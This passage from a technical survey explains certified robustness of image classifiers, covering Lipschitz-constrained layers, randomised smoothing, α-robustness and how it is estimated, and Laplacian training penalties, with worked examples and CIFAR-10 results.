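
Later designs guarantee the constant exactly. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into the layer's weights. The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. This brings the largest singular value to 1 but leaves the others below it, and a direction with singular value 0.1 shrinks by a factor of 100,000 over five such layers. Other formulas return an orthogonal matrix, which does not shrink any direction. One is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. In two dimensions this matrix is a rotation, and training sets the angle.

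Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, need more elaborate formulas. A third approach changes the training algorithm so that each update keeps the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such algorithm that works directly on convolutional weights. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, avoids the need for one by combining orthogonal matrices with a fixed operation that shifts the image. Attention layers remain an obstacle. Some replacements for them have a finite Lipschitz constant, but no transformer, the type of network built on attention, has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

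The certificate is valid only if L is not underestimated. The power method, the standard algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

A classifier can also get a known constant without any restriction on its layers. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and lets a base classifier vote on them. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If class A would receive a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, Brau and colleagues show that the scores Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) each have constant 1/σ, however steep the base classifier is. A's lead then has constant at most 2/σ, and the certified radius is

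(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius certified by randomized smoothing is about 0.32. The true shares have to be estimated from many votes, so the certificate holds only with high probability. In tests by Leino and colleagues, certifying the CIFAR-10 test images took more than ten hours with smoothing and less than half a second with a global Lipschitz bound.

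### Training for a larger gap

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny score gaps, which make its certificates useless. Ordinary training can enlarge the gaps by making the scores steeper, but the constraint on L prevents this. Larger gaps then require a decision boundary further from the training images, and the training objective has to reward that distance.

One such objective penalises each training image by

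max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

where M is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The penalty reaches zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the required gap is 0.20. Another method subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score during training, so that the class has to win by a wider margin. Both methods involve a trade-off. Brau and colleagues note that settings which raise certified accuracy at large radii lower accuracy on unaltered images. A more recent loss reduces the reward for images that are already well beyond the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

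More training data also improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 percentage points from adding artificially generated images. In another CIFAR-10 study they cite, doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. At that rate, further gains would soon require much more data.

### Abstaining near the boundary

On a connected input space, a classifier that uses two classes can't have a certified radius of ε at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to its boundary. Leino and colleagues therefore allow the classifier to abstain, written ⊥. A classifier is ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, it either gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. Regions assigned to different classes must therefore be separated by inputs on which the classifier abstains.

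To build such a classifier, they give ⊥ a score of its own. If class i has the highest ordinary score, then

F_⊥(x) = the largest value, over all j ≠ i, of F_j(x) + ε · K_ij

This threshold allows for the most that any other class's score could gain on class i's score within distance ε of x. If F_i(x) is above the threshold, no other score can exceed class i's within that distance, so the classifier predicts i.

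In the running example with ε = 0.5, F_⊥ is 2.5 above the losing score. At (2, 1), the scores are 2.5 for A, −2.5 for B and 0 for ⊥, so the classifier answers A. At (1.2, 0.5), which is 0.12 from the line, the scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 2.2, so it abstains. It abstains within 0.5 of the line on either side. Any input it labels A is therefore more than 1 away from any input it labels B, so the classifier is 1-globally robust.

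The doubling from 0.5 to 1 holds in general. If two inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of each. When both inputs get an answer, the original classifier must give the midpoint the same class as both, so the two answers agree.

A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the definition is only useful together with accuracy. Leino and colleagues handle this by treating ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct and then training in the usual way. With a small change, an adversary can still push an input that had an answer into the strip where the classifier abstains, but can't make the classifier output a different class.

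Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply similar reasoning to detecting attacks. If a change of size at most ε flips the decision, the new top class scored below the original one before the change, so afterwards it leads by at most √2 · L · ε. Refusing every input whose top two scores are that close therefore catches every such attack. Ordinary networks lack useful global bounds, so for these they use local estimates of L. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every attack they tried within the permitted size, but only 62–82% of those refusals came with a proof. The detectors can also refuse many unaltered images. With a radius of 0.5, one refused 93.6% of them, and 32.2% after the classifier had been trained on adversarial images.

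Leino and colleagues tested what training with a global bound can achieve in experiments from 2021. They used an L2 radius of 1.58 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 36/255 for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. A radius of 36/255 is the size of a change of 36 brightness levels in a single colour value.

| Network and data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
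|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Global bound, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Global bound, MNIST | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| Global bound, Tiny-ImageNet | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. Part of the difference arises because the product bound is still not exact, although training made it much tighter. A search for steep places found slopes equal to 83% of the bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the bound with the value found by the search would raise CIFAR-10 certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. This estimate is rough because the search value isn't a valid upper bound.

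Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about 7 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that used local bounds. This is surprising because a local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one. Leino and colleagues explain the result by proving that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then some other classifier makes the same decisions on those points and certifies all of them with its global constant. Certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, so a boundary midway between the classes is more than ε from every point. A score that grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary is equally steep everywhere. However, training may not find such a classifier, and the classifier may do badly on new inputs.

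### Scores that equal distances

A signed-distance classifier is a two-class classifier whose score s(x) is the distance from x to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certified radius |s(x)| equals the boundary distance, so a single run of the network gives that distance exactly and an attack cannot refine it. In the running example, dividing s by 5 gives a signed-distance classifier with score (3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)/5, which is 1 at (2, 1).

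For any score s with Lipschitz constant 1, |s(x)| is at most the distance from x to the boundary, because s is zero on the boundary and changes by no more than the distance travelled. The two are equal only if |s| falls at rate 1 along the shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues state that if s is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, then s equals the signed distance close to the boundary. This condition is much stricter than requiring the gradient's length to be at most 1. Farther away, smoothness can fail because the distance function has a crease at points with two nearest boundary points, such as those midway between two parts of the boundary.

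A certificate can be exact but still small. For example, a signed-distance classifier gives the correct distance to its boundary, but that distance is small for most of the data if the boundary runs close to most of the points.

### Does a small constant cost expressive power?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that controlling the Lipschitz constant layer by layer excludes useful functions. Their best-known example is the absolute value |x|, which has constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network with layers of norm at most 1 computes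 |x| exactly. They also penalised the weights of a two-layer network and got poor results on MNIST.

The MaxMin activation, a simple case of GroupSort, removes this obstacle. It takes numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first. Let the first layer turn x into (x, −x)/√2, which has norm 1. MaxMin reorders this to (|x|, −|x|)/√2. A second layer of norm 1 subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Brau and colleagues report a theorem for the L-infinity norm that GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues regard the question as open for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with many classes.

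Zhang and colleagues find a more serious limitation under the L-infinity norm, which changing the activation doesn't fix. Their example is the task of telling whether a black-and-white image with d pixels has any white pixels. Any two different images are at L-infinity distance 1, so a radius of 1/2 is possible. Thresholding the brightest pixel's value at 1/2 achieves this radius, because that value is 0 for an all-black image and 1 for all others. A linear layer with Lipschitz constant 1 must keep the sum of its absolute weights at or below 1. If it spreads them evenly, it computes the average brightness, which is only 1/d for an image with one white pixel. The best threshold is then 1/(2d), which gives a certified radius of 1/(2d).

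Their theorem shows that no network alternating such layers with elementwise activations can do better, whatever its depth. It covers every task that depends only on how many pixels are white, including this one, except the trivial task with a single answer. With 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006, compared with a possible 0.5. Huster and colleagues were therefore right about standard layers, and the problem extends beyond ReLU. But the function that solves the task has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the limitation comes from the layers rather than the small constant.

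The remedy is to include operations such as the maximum or, more generally, the k-th largest number in a list, which have Lipschitz constant 1 in the L-infinity norm. MaxMin sorts only two numbers at a time, so the depth required for some tasks grows in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet sorts all the inputs to a unit and then takes a weighted sum. On MNIST with an L-infinity radius of 0.3, it reached a certified accuracy of 93.4%, whereas the GroupSort network in their comparison achieved only a trivial result. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached 56.9% at a radius of 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255.

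In these 2022 results, the choice of layers made a large difference at the same constant, which agrees with the theory. However, in Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training for certificates lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0%. Their existence theorem rules out a small constant as the reason for errors on any finite set of sufficiently separated points, so the possible causes that remain are the choice of layers, the difficulty of training and performance on new images.

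## α-robustness: a limit on slope within a radius of the data

A global Lipschitz constant applies at every possible input, whereas Lassance and colleagues limit the slope only near chosen points, partly because training sets can contain very similar inputs of different classes, between which an accurate classifier has to change its scores steeply. They call a score function F α-robust over a set R at radius r, written F ∈ Robust_α(R, r), if

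‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ α ‖δ‖ for every x in R and every δ with ‖δ‖ < r

The set R contains the points to protect. Ideally it would include every valid input, but in practice it is usually the training set. The limit applies within a radius r of each point in R, and α is the steepest slope allowed there.

A function with Lipschitz constant α satisfies the definition for every R and every r. The converse holds if R is the whole input space, however small r is, because we can divide the straight line between any x and x′ into steps shorter than r. Each step changes the scores by at most α times its length, so the total change is at most α‖x − x′‖. The definition is therefore weaker than the Lipschitz condition only because R leaves out most of the input space.

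Every comparison in α-robustness is between a point of R and a point within r of it. Lassance and colleagues describe the property as being locally α-Lipschitz within r of each point, but a local Lipschitz constant normally compares all pairs of points in the ball, so it can be larger. For the one-input function s(x) = 4 − x², a step of t from x = 1 changes s by −t(2 + t), so the absolute slope measured from x = 1 stays below 2 + r. The local Lipschitz constant of the same ball is 2(1 + r). With r = 1, the two values are 3 and 4.

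### The smallest slope that works at each radius

For a given classifier and set R, α_lim(r) is the smallest α for which the classifier is α-robust at radius r. It can't decrease as r grows, because a larger radius only adds changes to check, and it never exceeds the global Lipschitz constant. For a smooth F and a finite R, it approaches the largest slope at the points of R as r shrinks to zero.

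Lassance and colleagues illustrate α_lim with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and R = {−10, 10}. The sigmoid is almost flat at both points and steep only near 0, where it crosses 1/2. The following values come from applying the definition directly.

| Radius r | α_lim(r) | Local Lipschitz constant within r of either point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
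| 10 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 12.5 or more | 0.074 | 0.25 |

α_lim stays near zero until r approaches 10, where the neighbourhoods of the two points reach the boundary between the classes. It then levels off at 0.074, less than a third of the global Lipschitz constant of 1/4. The steep part of the sigmoid lies 10 away from both points, and the output can't change by more than 1 in total, so the average slope from either point is never large.

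The paper's second example has two training points of different classes, say at 0 and 1 on a line, and a classifier that outputs 0 to the left of the midpoint and 1 to the right. This function has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at 1/2. But the output is constant within 1/2 of each training point, so α_lim(1/2) = 0. For any larger r, a change just over 1/2 moves the output by 1, a slope of 2. Longer changes give smaller slopes, so α_lim stays at 2.

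The same pattern holds for any classifier that outputs only its decision, coded as a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Let Δ be the smallest distance from any point of R to the decision boundary. Changing the decision moves the output by √2 in the L2 norm, so α_lim(r) is 0 for r up to Δ and √2/Δ beyond it. The curve therefore gives no information beyond the minimum margin, Δ.

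A classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest training point has α = 0 within a radius of half the class separation around each training point. If x + δ is less than half the class separation from a training point x, it is more than half the class separation from every training point of another class, so its nearest training point still has the class of x. Lassance and colleagues use this to argue that accuracy on the training set never rules out α-robustness at a small enough radius, provided no two classes share a point.

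### Composing layers

A deep network has too many stages for a direct check of the whole function to be easy, so Lassance and colleagues give a rule for combining limits on single layers. Let the layers be f₁, …, f_n with slope limits α₁, …, α_n, and write

a_ℓ = α₁ · α₂ · … · α_ℓ, with a₀ = 1

Suppose each layer f_ℓ is α_ℓ-robust at radius r · a_(ℓ−1) around the values that the earlier layers produce from the points of R. Then the whole network is a_n-robust over R at radius r.

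To prove this, take any x in R and any δ of size less than r. Suppose the first ℓ − 1 layers have turned δ into a change δ′ of size at most a_(ℓ−1)‖δ‖, which is true before the first layer, where δ′ = δ. If a_(ℓ−1) is positive, δ′ is smaller than r · a_(ℓ−1), so the limit on f_ℓ applies. That layer turns δ′ into a change of size at most α_ℓ‖δ′‖, which is at most a_ℓ‖δ‖. Repeating this for every layer gives the result. If some α is zero, the change vanishes at that layer, and the later layers receive the same inputs as they do for x.

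The 2019 paper also requires each α_ℓ to be at most 1. The proof doesn't need this condition, and the doctoral thesis of the definition's lead author, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020), states and proves the rule without it. The condition does keep the required radii from growing. With r = 0.4 and a first layer of slope 0.5, the second layer needs to satisfy its limit only at radius 0.2. If the first layer has slope 3, that radius rises to 1.2, where the second layer may be much steeper.

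The rule gives only an upper bound on the network's α_lim, and the bound can be loose for the same reason that a product of spectral norms can be.

Lassance and colleagues expect that putting a tight limit on a few layers and leaving the others free would be too restrictive for training to succeed. Most methods they review constrain every layer. The thesis adds that this approach would conflict with residual connections, which let a network bypass individual blocks.

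### From slope to decision

The definition uses neither the correct label nor the score gap. A classifier that gives every input the same scores has α = 0 at every radius, whatever its accuracy. A small positive α alone does not guarantee a stable decision, because the decision can still change within r if the top two scores are nearly equal. The scores can also vary steeply within the ball without changing the decision, so a stable decision does not imply a small α.

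The score gap supplies what is missing. Suppose F is α-robust over R at radius r in the L2 norm, and a point x of R has score gap m. Then

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖₂ < r and ‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · α)

Since δ is smaller than r, the score vector moves by at most α‖δ‖₂. As in the global case, the top class's lead over any other class then shrinks by at most √2 α‖δ‖₂, which is less than m.

A larger r permits larger changes but can raise α. For s(x) = 4 − x² with scores s/2 and −s/2, the gap at x = 1 is 3 and √2 · α is 2 + r, so the decision is safe within the smaller of r and 3/(2 + r). Both equal 1 when r = 1, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The local Lipschitz constant certified a distance of only 0.82 here, because it also depends on steep slopes between pairs of points that don't include x.

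The link also shows why α can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the scores. In the running example, where s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, α_lim(r) equals the global constant of about 3.54 at every radius and for every R. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises α_lim to 35.4, but the gap grows by the same factor, so the guaranteed distance at (2, 1) remains 1. Dividing the original scores by 4 lowers α_lim to 0.88, which satisfies a requirement such as α ≤ 1. Neither rescaling changes any decision. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore use m/α, preferably with m and α taken at the same point. Dividing the smallest gap in R by the largest slope in R is valid but pessimistic, because the two may occur at different points.

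### Raw scores or probabilities

Measuring α after softmax might seem to solve the problem, since probabilities sum to 1 and so have a fixed scale. The 2019 paper leaves this choice open, but the thesis specifies a softmax decision.

Softmax at least halves any limit on the slope of the logits. Luo and colleagues prove this for the L2 norm by bounding a variance. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the space of logits. The slope matrix of softmax is symmetric, and its stretch along v equals the variance of the entries of v when each entry is weighted by the softmax probability of its class. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. The entries of v span at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) extends the constant to every Lp norm with p ≥ 1, including L-infinity. By the composition rule, if the logits are α-robust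 over R at radius r, the probabilities are α/2-robust over the same set at the same radius.

The converse does not hold, because softmax is almost flat where one class has nearly all the probability, so steep logits can produce almost constant probabilities there. The running example with R = {(2, 1)} shows how multiplying the logits by 10 changes the curve in this case.

| Radius r | α_lim, logits | α_lim, logits × 10 | α_lim, probabilities | α_lim, probabilities after logits × 10 |
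|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 35.4 | 0.20 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 3.54 | 35.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 35.4 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

When α_lim is computed on probabilities, scaling changes the shape of the curve. The scaled classifier appears billions of times more robust than the unscaled one at radius 0.5 and less robust at radius 2, although both have the same boundary at distance 1. As the scaling factor grows further, the probabilities approach a hard decision, for which α_lim is 0 up to r = 1 and √2 beyond. A small α_lim at a small radius may therefore only mean that the classifier is very confident.

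Probabilities can still give a good certificate if the gap is also measured in probabilities. At (2, 1) that gap is 0.987. With r = 1 and α = 0.698, the decision is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.987/(√2 · 0.698) = 1, which is the full distance to the boundary. With the global constant of the same probabilities, the certified distance was only 0.39.

Another drawback of raw scores is that their size depends on training. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct class. This loss reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which would require an infinite difference between logits. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows that minimising cross-entropy therefore enlarges the logits, and that the ideal logit function for this loss has no finite Lipschitz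 constant. The value of α on raw scores can thus depend on how long training lasted and how strongly it penalised large weights. Training on adversarial images tends to shrink the logits, so differences in raw α between training methods are partly differences in the size of the scores.

### Inputs but not weights

The informal description of robustness that accompanies α-robustness also covers changes to the parameters, but the formula changes only x. α_lim depends only on the function a network computes, so it is the same for two networks that compute that function with different weights. Suppose two networks each multiply a single input by two weights in turn, one with weights 1 and 1, the other with 100 and 0.01. Both return x unchanged and have α_lim = 1 at every radius. Adding an error of 0.01 to the second weight of each raises the first network's slope to 1.01 and the second network's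 to 2.

Errors in the intermediate values fit the definition better, because such an error is a change to the next layer's input. If the later layers satisfy their slope limits at a large enough radius, the scores change by at most the size of the error times the product of those limits.

### The estimated curves on CIFAR-10

Lassance and colleagues estimated α_lim for five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the L-infinity norm. They also classified the training methods by which part of the definition each one addresses.

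| Network | Training method | Where it acts | Limits the slope directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary training | – | No |
| Parseval | Penalty that pushes each layer's constant towards 1 | Whole input space | Yes, but loosely |
| L2-nonexpansive | Layers built so that L2 distances don't grow | Whole input space | Yes |
| Laplacian | Penalty on changes in the distances between classes | Training set | Approximately |
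| Adversarially trained | Training on images altered by a multi-step attack | Training set and the altered images | No |

The Parseval limit is loose because the method does not constrain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the intermediate values and can increase the slope again. The L2-nonexpansive design also limits how far distances between examples can shrink, so that the network doesn't collapse the classes together.

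Lassance and colleagues took 100 training images for each network, added 1,000 draws of Gaussian noise and estimated α_lim at a range of radii, up to 0.4 in the plot on their conference slides. Every curve rose with r and then levelled off. The standard network's curve rose soonest and reached the highest plateau. The Parseval and Laplacian networks levelled off at larger radii and lower values. The L2-nonexpansive and adversarially trained networks had the two lowest plateaus. The adversarially trained network's curve changed markedly at a radius of about 0.3, while the L2-nonexpansive network's stayed almost constant.

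Lassance and colleagues attribute the standard network's high plateau to scores that can change sharply over short distances and to outputs on training images that are close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, which gives them further to move. They take the later levelling-off of the Parseval and Laplacian curves as a sign of a larger margin. They explain the flat L2-nonexpansive curve by saying that the network's function is almost linear between training examples, which may also be why that network made the most errors on unaltered images.

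The margin explanation is plausible for networks with near-certain outputs. No probability can change by more than 1, so an input change of L-infinity size t can't produce a slope above 1/t. A high plateau is therefore possible only if the output changes a lot over a short distance. But a low plateau can result from low confidence as well as from a large margin. Replacing each probability p of a ten-class network with 0.5p + 0.05 keeps the sum at 1 and leaves every decision the same, but halves α_lim at every radius. A network that is merely less confident therefore gets a lower curve, and one that returns 10% for every class gets the best curve possible. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that some of the networks with lower plateaus misclassify training examples. Dividing each slope by the score gap at the same image would have helped distinguish lower confidence from a larger margin.

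The networks differed in more than their training method. Three came from one earlier study, and the other two came from the papers that introduced their methods. The adversarially trained network had more layers and parameters than the others and was trained with ordinary data augmentation, such as slightly altered copies of the training images. The L2-nonexpansive network had no residual connections. Lassance and colleagues say these differences make the comparison not entirely fair.

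The order of the curves agreed with the networks' relative accuracy under Gaussian noise, and adversarial training also gave the smallest loss on a corruption benchmark. On the slides, Lassance and colleagues present this as a way to predict robustness from training images alone. The agreement is at most suggestive, because there were only five networks and they differed in many respects. The 2019 paper concludes that smoothness near class boundaries improves robustness, while the thesis concludes that smoothness near the examples does. The thesis's conclusion is closer to what the definition measures, since R contains examples and the boundary matters only if it comes within r of them.

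### Why random draws give too low a value

α_lim is the largest slope over every change smaller than r. The largest slope in a sample can't exceed it, so random sampling can only underestimate α_lim, apart from errors in the arithmetic. More draws can raise the estimate but never lower it. The same holds for the choice of images, because α_lim over the whole training set is at least as large as over 100 of its members.

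Sampling can greatly underestimate the maximum slope. Suppose a score is the sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Raising every number by t raises the score by 3,072t, so the true slope in the L-infinity norm is 3,072. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each number typically changes the sum by about 55σ (the square root of 3,072, times σ), and by about 250σ in the most extreme of 100,000 draws. The largest change to any single number in a draw is typically about 3.7σ, so the largest slope in the sample is around 70, and the true slope is more than 40 times larger.

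Real networks aren't plain sums, so the factor will differ from network to network, which could change the ranking of the curves. Adversarial training, for example, reduces the slope in directions that random noise rarely hits. The published curves are best taken as a measure of sensitivity to Gaussian noise near training images. They can't support a certificate, since an α that is ten times too small makes m/(√2 · α) ten times too large.

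*The robust way to stack and bag* (Tholeti and Kalyani, 2022) finds the largest slope from each test point within an L-infinity ball, then averages these slopes over the test points. It measures output changes by the sum of their absolute values. Like α_lim, this measure fixes one end of each comparison at a data point, but the average can hide a few very steep places that would determine α_lim. When estimating the largest slope, a search that follows the gradient finds steeper directions than random noise does.

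They report this measure for several small networks trained on MNIST. Among three convolutional networks, the average slope fell from 13.5 to 4.6 to 2.5 as depth increased, while accuracy under a multi-step attack rose from 28.8% to 79.5% to 87.4%. A combination of the three networks had a higher slope than the deepest network, at 3.3, but also higher accuracy under the same attack, at 94.5%. A larger score gap could explain this result, since slope alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

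Another approach computes the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every score in every input direction, at sampled points. Its norm gives the steepest slope at a point over all directions, so sampling only has to search over points, not directions. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into boxes and draws more samples from those where the slopes so far have been large or variable. With the same number of samples, this came closer to the true value than uniform sampling did. On untrained networks with 64 units per layer, it handled 11 hidden layers within a minute, while an exact method handled only three.

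The result is still a lower bound, but on the local Lipschitz constant rather than on α_lim. For example, the sigmoid's slope at 0 is 0.25, and sampling within 12.5 of the point 10 would find values close to that, although α_lim there is only 0.074. A Jacobian computed at a point of R itself gives a lower bound on α_lim at every radius.

An upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant is also an upper bound on α_lim, so it can support a certificate. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes such a bound for feed-forward networks in the L2 norm, one layer at a time. For each unit, the algorithm uses the input at the centre of the ball and a proven limit on the slope up to that unit to calculate the range of inputs the unit can receive. For example, if a ReLU unit receives 2 at the centre, the slope limit is 3 and the ball has radius 0.5, the unit's input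 stays between 0.5 and 3.5, so the ReLU is on throughout the ball and has slope exactly 1. With a radius of 1, the range is −1 to 5, so the unit may switch off and the algorithm has to allow for any slope from 0 to 1. The algorithm then uses the narrower slope ranges to tighten the limits for the next layer.

Computation grows linearly with the number of layers, and each result is a proven upper bound. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bounds were much tighter than global ones, and for very small balls they approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. For a point x with score gap m, such a bound can replace α in the condition for an unchanged decision, with r set to the ball's radius.

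## Laplacian networks: a training penalty based on distances between classes

A Laplacian network is an ordinary classifier trained with a penalty on how much each layer changes the similarity between images of different classes. *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) proposed the penalty a year before the definition of α-robustness, which grew out of that work. The journal version, *Laplacian networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2021), presents the penalty as a way to make a network α-robust.

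### From a slope limit to distances between classes

Cross-entropy training pushes the outputs for images of different classes towards vectors that are √2 apart in the L2 norm. If two such images are 0.1 apart, the network has to stretch that distance by a factor of about 14.

A layer that is α-robust at radius r around its training inputs can stretch the distance between two of those inputs by at most a factor of α if they are less than r apart. Choosing a separate α for every layer would be hard, so Lassance and colleagues aim for α = 1 throughout. They then replace this limit with the simpler goal of keeping distances between examples of different classes roughly constant, on average, from layer to layer.

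This goal is only loosely related to α-robustness. A limit of α = 1 forbids stretching but allows shrinking, and it applies only to pairs closer than r. The goal applies to pairs of training images at any distance, but not to the other inputs near those images, which α-robustness also covers. A network can therefore meet the goal without being α-robust for any small α.

### How the penalty works

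The network is trained on batches of 100 images. After each ReLU, the network represents every image by a list of non-negative numbers. The cosine similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no unit is active for both images. These similarities form a matrix M, which describes a graph with images as nodes and similarities as link weights.

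For a class c, the label signal s has a 1 for each image in the class and a 0 for every other image. Let D be the diagonal matrix of M's row sums. The graph Laplacian is L = D − M, and

sᵀLs = the sum, over all unordered pairs of images i and j, of M_ij (s_i − s_j)²

The squared difference is 1 if exactly one of the two images belongs to class c, and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the similarities between images in class c and the other images in the batch, counting each pair once. (The published formula sums over i and j separately, which would count each pair twice, but this only rescales the penalty.) A small value means that similar images tend to have the same label, and in graph signal processing such a signal is called smooth.

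In an example with three images, images 1 and 2 are in class A and image 3 is in class B. Before a layer, image 3 has similarity 0.6 to image 1 and 0.2 to image 2. The label signal of class A is (1, 1, 0), so sᵀLs = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The similarity between images 1 and 2 has no effect. After the layer, both cross-class similarities are 0.1, so sᵀLs = 0.2, a change of 0.6. The change is the same for class B because it has the same cross-class pairs.

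The penalty for layer ℓ adds up these changes over the classes:

δ_ℓ = the sum over classes c of |sᵀLs after the layer − sᵀLs before it|

In the example, δ = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Training minimises the sum of the cross-entropy, the usual weight decay and γ times the average δ over the layers, where γ is a small constant.

The 2018 formula sums over the classes before taking the absolute value, so a rise for one class can cancel a fall for another. The 2021 formula takes the absolute value for each class separately, but the pseudo-code in the same paper keeps only the total over the classes. It is therefore unclear which version produced the published results.

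The CIFAR-10 experiments also replaced L with its square. The i-th entry of Ls is, up to its sign, the total similarity of image i to the images on the other side of the class division. Since sᵀL²s is the sum of the squares of these entries, images that strongly resemble the other side count for more. In the example, this sum falls from 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.8² = 1.04 to 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06.

Lassance and colleagues justify using powers of L with an earlier theorem about the quantity (sᵀLᵐs / sᵀs)^(1/m). For large m and unlimited data, this quantity indicates how densely the data fill the region where the classes overlap. Real classes usually overlap somewhat, so a network that drives the quantity to nearly zero may be fitting peculiarities of its training set. The theorem gives a reason to limit how far the quantity falls, but it offers little guidance for a batch of 100 images with m =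 2. Lassance and colleagues chose m = 2 because it worked about as well as any other value they tried.

### Stretching, squeezing and single points

If cross-class similarity falls, the layer is moving the classes apart. Moving them too far apart makes the scores steep, which corresponds to a large α. If the similarity rises, the layer is moving the classes together, which reduces the margin and corresponds to a small r. Taking the absolute value of the change penalises both. If a later layer in the example raised the sum from 0.2 back to 0.8, that would again add 0.6 to the penalty for each class. Parseval training, by contrast, limits stretching in every direction but can leave the classes squeezed together. The graph penalty ignores similarities within a class, so the network can still gather each class into a cluster.

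The penalty depends on sums, so it guarantees nothing about any single image. If the layer had changed the similarities from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty would be zero with either L or L², even though image 3 would have moved away from image 1 and towards image 2. The penalty also guarantees nothing about small changes to an image, because it never compares an image with altered copies of itself. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty controls distances only in the directions between training examples, and suggest adding Parseval training to cover the other directions.

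Because the penalty uses cosine similarity, it also doesn't limit uniform scaling. A layer that multiplies every list by 10 has a slope of 10, but its penalty is zero because all angles stay the same.

The penalty also does less to spread change evenly over the layers than its description suggests. Suppose a class's sum has to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 over three steps. The penalty is 0.6 whether the sum falls in a single drop of 0.6 or three drops of 0.2. Only a smaller total fall or fewer reversals would lower it. Squaring the differences would favour gradual change, since the penalty would be 0.12 for the three small drops and 0.36 for the single large one.

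Lassance and colleagues found that the penalty kept the sums more nearly constant from layer to layer in trained networks, averaged over 100 batches. In networks trained on the L² version, however, the effect was hard to see when they measured it with L, so it is difficult to attribute those networks' gains to constant average distances.

### Slopes and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Lassance and colleagues trained the same 18-layer residual architecture on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with Parseval training, with the graph penalty, and with both. They used no data augmentation and usually did ten training runs per method. This is a fairer comparison than their 2019 one.

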